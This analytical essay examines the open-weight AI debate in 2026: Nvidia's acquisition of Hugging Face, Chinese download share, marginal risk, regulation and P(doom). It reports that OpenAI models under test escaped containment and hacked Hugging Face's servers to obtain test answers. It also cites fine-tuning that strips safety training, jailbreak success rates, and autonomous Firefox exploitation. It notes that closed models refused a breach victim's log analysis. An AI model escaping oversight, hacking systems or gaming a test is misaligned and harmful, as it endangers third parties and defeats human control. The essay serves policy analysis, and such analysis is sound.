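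Some companies are also candidates, because they profit when others use AI. Nvidia, the obvious example, has released more than 500 models on the Hub by Huang's count, and everyone who uses them needs chips. Kirsch argues that when anyone can offer the same model, providers compete on price, and customers' money goes mainly to pay for the computing. Artzi adds that Nvidia benefits if training and deployment are spread across many companies, none of them big enough to design its own chips. *The Bigger Bet Behind Nvidia's $12.9 Billion Hugging Face Deal* (Booth, 2026) likewise describes the purchase as a hedge against Nvidia's biggest customers making their own chips.

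Parekh puts Nvidia's revenue for its latest quarter at $96 billion, about 640 times Hugging Face's revenue for a whole year. That does not prove Kirsch right, since much of Nvidia's revenue comes from closed developers. But it shows that a thriving collection of open models can coexist with an extremely concentrated supply of the hardware they run on.

Barak's claim is strongest for control over how people use a model. After attackers breached Hugging Face's systems in July, closed American models refused to process the attack logs, so the company analysed them with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

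There is also some evidence of dispersal among developers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share of Hub downloads to unaffiliated developers, community groups and Chinese companies. It also describes new intermediaries who compress other people's models or adapt them to new purposes. These intermediaries are builders in Chaumond's sense, and most could not have done this work on a closed model, but they depend on somebody else to train the original.

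Ball, Kirsch and Barak can therefore all be partly right. Open weights spread control over existing models widely but do much less to spread the ability to train new ones, and they may well make chipmakers richer.

### The Chinese share of downloads

Delangue told CNBC that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the Hub over the past year, more than any other country's (Stan, 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). He attributed this to Chinese developers building openly on one another's work while the big American developers were "building in silos". Stan remarks that this explanation suits a company whose business is hosting open models.

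Download counts don't show how many people use a model. One automated system may download the same small model thousands of times, while a hosting company may download a large one once and serve it to a million people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise. The 41% also excludes closed models, so it is not a share of all AI use.

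Even so, the trend tests the claim that open models disperse power. Strong Chinese competitors have spread power out compared with a world in which a few American companies supplied nearly everyone. But a European company that builds everything on Qwen still depends on a foreign supplier, though less immediately, since Alibaba cannot cut off the copy the company already has. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* makes a similar case for governments, which can adapt a model to local data under their own laws and run it on domestic hardware.

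The company still needs Alibaba to release the next model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, their users would keep the models they had but slowly fall behind. Those users could switch to another developer's open models only if somebody outside China was still paying to train good ones. The claim that open weights disperse power therefore depends on several independent developers continuing to release them.

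### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face used to present its independence as a safeguard. An employee told the Reuters Institute that having diverse investors had mattered to Delangue, Chaumond and Wolf because it gave the company freedom and neutrality. Fortune reported that the company turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because it did not want a single dominant investor. A year later, it agreed to sell itself to Nvidia for $12.93 billion.

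According to Parekh, Delangue approached Nvidia and said the July breach had prompted him to do so, because it showed him how much Hugging Face needed open models. That is a clearer reason to want more open models than to sell the Hub to the company that dominates AI chips. All three founders and their staff are to join Nvidia, where Delangue told CNBC they would run an "independently neutral platform", according to DW. Wolf called the company's history "a wild ride" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), but the coverage includes no comment from Chaumond, so it is not known whether he sees a conflict between the sale and his earlier views, or how he reconciles them.

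Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to every developer's models and that users could choose any cloud provider and any make of chip. These promises are specific enough that breaking them would be easy to notice. But he made them in a blog post, and he has since left the leadership of Nvidia. Le Monde Informatique reported in November that his departure had put Nvidia's strategy on open models in doubt, and that Delangue had responded by restating his commitment to them.

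Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not final. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) said in late October that Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. Nvidia was also in talks to buy or invest further in Reflection AI, an American developer of open models that it already backs. If both deals go through, Nvidia will supply most AI chips, own the main site for sharing models and have a large stake in a developer of open models.

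A new owner of the Hub could harm rivals without removing any models. It could rank Nvidia's models higher in search, make the site's tools work best on Nvidia's chips, or neglect support for other hardware. Open weights offer some protection, because anyone with a copy can usually publish it elsewhere, and Alibaba's ModelScope already hosts many of the same models. But getting the Hub's users to switch sites would be much harder than copying the files.

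## Safety objections to open weights and the dispute over regulation

People can easily copy open-weight models, which would protect users from a hostile owner of the Hub but also means that nobody can recall a model after its release. If a developer learns that its released model helps people break into computers, it can shut off a closed model the same day, but with an open one it can only delete the files from its own page, and other people's copies remain.

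In a post that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as one reason open weights may be riskier than closed models. He added that developers can hardly apply safeguards to open models or monitor how people use them.

The developer of a closed service usually trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs separate filters on its servers to check inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusal training without the filters. Because that training only adjusted the weights, anyone who has them can adjust them again. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the rate at which Meta's model refused harmful requests to about 1% on two standard tests.

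Many users would not need to retrain a model to get past its safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison should be treated with some caution.

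Running a model locally keeps its use private, which also makes misuse hard to monitor. Anthropic can notice a customer who spends a week probing a bank's network and close the account, but Moonshot cannot see what anyone does with a copy of Kimi K3 on their own servers. Chaumond included privacy in his April list of reasons for running models locally, and that privacy protects criminals as well as legitimate users such as hospitals.

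### Marginal risk

These objections apply to every open model, including many that are too weak to hurt anyone, so they can't show that a particular release is dangerous. Defenders of open weights usually reply that what matters is marginal risk, the expected harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models and tools. If a model only repeats dangerous advice that anyone can find with a search engine, its marginal risk is close to zero.

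Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Someone who claims that open models increase a threat should first say what the threat is, how serious it already is without them, and how well existing defences work against it. They can then show how much open models add to the threat and how hard the addition would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was not good enough to do this for most kinds of misuse.

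The answer also depends on what the release is compared with. If each of ten successive models makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the model before it, each release looks harmless beside its predecessor, but together they raise the attack's chance of success by 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Comparisons with closed models can mislead too. A closed model may have had the same ability for months, but if its filters stop most criminals from using it, an open release still gives those criminals a new ability.

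Chaumond has made no known argument about marginal risk. His post about Palantir comes closest, but it doesn't compare the world before and after a model's release.

### How catching up shortens the warning

If open models are close behind closed ones, dangerous abilities also reach the public sooner. The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. Anthropic used it deliberately when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities, such as GLM-5.3, had become widely available.

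The argument that the lag is only a few months therefore implies that defenders get only a few months' warning. Delangue went further in August, saying in a remark quoted by Stan that he "wouldn't be surprised" if Chinese developers began to dominate at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. If they did so with open models, defenders would get no warning from an earlier closed model, and their only head start would be whatever the open developer chose to give them.

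Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and let selected security partners use it in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so it had reason to expect this ability.

Chaumond's claim about his MacBook is also awkward for his position on safety. A model of 1.6 trillion parameters needs rented servers, so a cloud company could in principle notice abuse and cut off the customer. No cloud company could do that if a model that matched the latest Opus ran on an offline laptop. Qwen3.6 27B is probably not that good, but open developers are working towards a model that is.

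One can believe that open models are nearly as good as closed ones and still think releasing them is safe, but the safety then has to come from better defences, because the models are no longer too weak to be dangerous.

### The Firefox result

The clearest measurement of the danger appeared in October, in the Epoch AI report *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). Mozilla publishes repairs to security flaws in Firefox some time before users receive the update, and an attacker can study a repair to learn about the flaw. The report found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay by itself. The model produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing each. Visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on a user's computer.

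The $1,000 excludes a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. They also spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome, where every attempt failed, but they warn that a stronger open model or better instructions might succeed.

This is quite good evidence of marginal risk because it compares the attack's difficulty before and after Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues say that such attacks used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, so few people could carry them out. Far more people can carry them out now that GLM-5.3 is available.

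However, Ament and colleagues paid companies, including Zhipu, to run GLM-5.3 for them, and none of those companies refused or stopped the work, though they could have monitored it. Some of the danger in this case therefore came from careless hosting, which a government could regulate without restricting the release of weights. Determined attackers could still run the model themselves if they had the hardware.

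Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers get patches to users faster, and they make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall. They also told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw used in the attacks on the latest versions, and Mozilla fixed it in its 27 October release.

### The July breach and the defender's argument

Hugging Face's case for open models in cybersecurity rests largely on an attack on its own servers. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype. It had made them less likely to refuse and left its usual filters off to measure the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) later explained that the models escaped from the isolated test system, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them.

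Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down before it knew who was responsible. To find out what the intruder had done, its staff had to review a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the staff first tried closed frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen passwords, inside the company.

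Delangue made the breach central to his public argument. "We defended ourselves with an open model", he told CBS in an interview that Stan quotes. In September he addressed a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security, to which France had also invited Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), which mostly paraphrases the speech, he said the main danger was asymmetry, with a few private companies controlling the strongest systems. He also said that vital infrastructure should not depend on models that outsiders cannot inspect, and he wanted companies to be required to publish full logs when their agents escape from a test.

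The breach supports part of this. Safeguards that cannot tell a victim from an attacker will sometimes fail the victim, and an open model on the company's own servers was a fast, private alternative. The breach also shows that keeping weights secret does not guarantee safety, since a closed developer's own models carried out the intrusion.

But those models were dangerous because OpenAI had removed their safeguards and failed to contain them. If a developer released the weights of models with the same abilities, anyone could remove their safeguards and run them without containment. Hugging Face could also have avoided the refusals without open weights, through a scheme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to closed models. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a scheme after the attack. But a company has to arrange that access before an emergency, and then send its stolen passwords to another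 firm. Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion than Delangue did. It advised defenders to have a capable local model ready, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

GLM-5.2 was not the strongest model at the time either. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rated its hacking skills about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on short exercises. GLM-5.2 was still capable enough to analyse the log, so the argument for giving defenders an open model doesn't necessarily justify releasing the most capable one.

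GLM-5.2 also appealed to attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's limits, while the security firm Graphistry recommended it for defensive work.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the field. A software company can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to everyone. Amodei worries much more about biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from common materials, while a vaccination campaign takes years. Defenders there would still be at a disadvantage even if both sides had the same model.

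Nathan Lambert and the writer Kevin Xu offer a different defence in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), repeating the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". This argument works well for the software that runs a model, which people can read line by line, but less well for the weights, since nobody can find a hidden behaviour by reading billions of numbers.

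Chaumond was Hugging Face's chief technology officer during the breach and was presumably involved in the response, but he is not known to have commented publicly on the incident.

### SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the best-known American attempt to regulate frontier models before 2026. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, and it required their developers to guard against catastrophic misuse. Developers of open models worried most about their duties for modified versions of those models, because they cannot control what other people do with the weights.

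Hugging Face objected to the bill but did not ask the legislature to reject it. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) said they supported the goal of responsible development and praised the bill's plan for public computing power. They also said the bill needed changes to its fundamental structure, and asked for a clearer definition of the "reasonable assurance" required of developers, limits on a new regulator's freedom to decide which models the law covered, and a broader definition of open source.

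The letter compared an AI developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison was reasonable for many models of 2024 but is much less convincing for GLM-5.3, because a word processor doesn't supply the criminal's skill. A week after the letter, the legislature dropped the bill's new regulator and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". It passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because the bill's rules were based on a model's size rather than how people used the model.

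Other critics had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in *Open Letter*, a petition by professors, founders and engineers. It listed 228 signatures in September 2024, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the e/acc movement. Chaumond is not on the list, and neither is anyone who gave Hugging Face as an employer. His absence is weak evidence of his opinion, since he may never have seen the petition, but he should not be counted among its supporters. No comment of his own on the bill is known.

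Hugging Face took a formal position on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in July 2023, when it joined GitHub, Creative Commons and others in publishing the paper *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They wanted the law to protect people who publish AI components in public repositories and to make the duties on large models proportionate. Lawmakers granted part of this. The Act as adopted in 2024 excuses developers of open models from some paperwork if the licence is free enough, but they must still summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. No statement by Chaumond on the Act has come to light, although he once advised the French economy ministry on digital affairs.

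### Anthropic's testing proposal

The dispute returned in the summer of 2026, when officials in Washington were reportedly thinking of banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

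A few days later, Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter that urged Washington not to restrict open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). PPC Land counted 77 firms among the signatories. A company's signature would not show Chaumond's personal view, and he is not known to have signed any open letter on AI regulation.

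Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and said that banning American businesses from using dangerous ones would not stop criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He also wanted mandatory pre-release tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic had already proposed similar requirements to governments in June, in a framework that also called for outside evaluators and public reporting of results (Anthropic, 2026).

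One reply is that such testing could amount to a ban on open release, depending on what a model must do to pass. A closed developer can show that its model is safe with the filters on, because they will stay on, while an open developer has to assume that somebody will remove its model's safeguards. If both must show that the public cannot get dangerous help from their model, an open model with dangerous abilities would fail even where a closed model with the same abilities could pass. The law would then in effect forbid open release above a certain level of ability. Lambert and Xu had warned in June, before Amodei's post, that new rules might ban open source "inadvertently or intentionally".

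Amodei answers that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions research into training methods that might make open weights safer. But if those methods fail, his proposal would stop the most capable open releases, and he would presumably accept that as the right result. He and the open-weight advocates therefore disagree about how dangerous a model must be before nobody should release it, which the word "ban" obscures. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle but also points to the interests of well-capitalised developers. Anthropic would gain if its cheapest competitors failed the test.

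Enforcement is the larger problem because the strongest open models are Chinese. An American law could stop Amazon from releasing Ergo but not Zhipu from releasing GLM-5.3. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, with China's agreement, and thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons because China fears them too. Without it, mandatory testing would mostly hold back American open models and give their users more reason to choose Chinese ones.

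Delangue wants fewer new laws. In September he argued that existing cybercrime laws were probably sufficient (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*). Those laws punish people who break into computers, but they do little to slow the spread of tools for doing it. That same month he asked the Security Council for compulsory publication of logs. This would require new rules, but they would apply to the companies running the agents, not those releasing weights.

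### The argument over P(doom)

Part of this disagreement comes from very different estimates of P(doom), or "probability of doom", which people in the field usually use to mean the chance that AI kills or permanently overpowers humanity. Chaumond is not known to have given an estimate, and the figures that circulated in the autumn of 2026 came from other people.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote on X around September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The economist Tim Harford quoted the post in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he doubted such estimates and suggested that people who find the question too complicated simply make up a number. At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November, Delangue put the risk close to zero and said that the real danger came from building AI behind closed doors, according to IT之家's *Hugging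 Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026).

Delangue's estimate supports his case for openness because, if the total chance of catastrophe is close to zero, any open model must add very little to the risk of extinction. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate can't assume this and needs to examine each release. Neither man's estimate rests on anything like the Firefox experiment, whose result others can check. Even if P(doom) were zero, a release might still cause an unknown number of ordinary break-ins, such as the one at Hugging Face.
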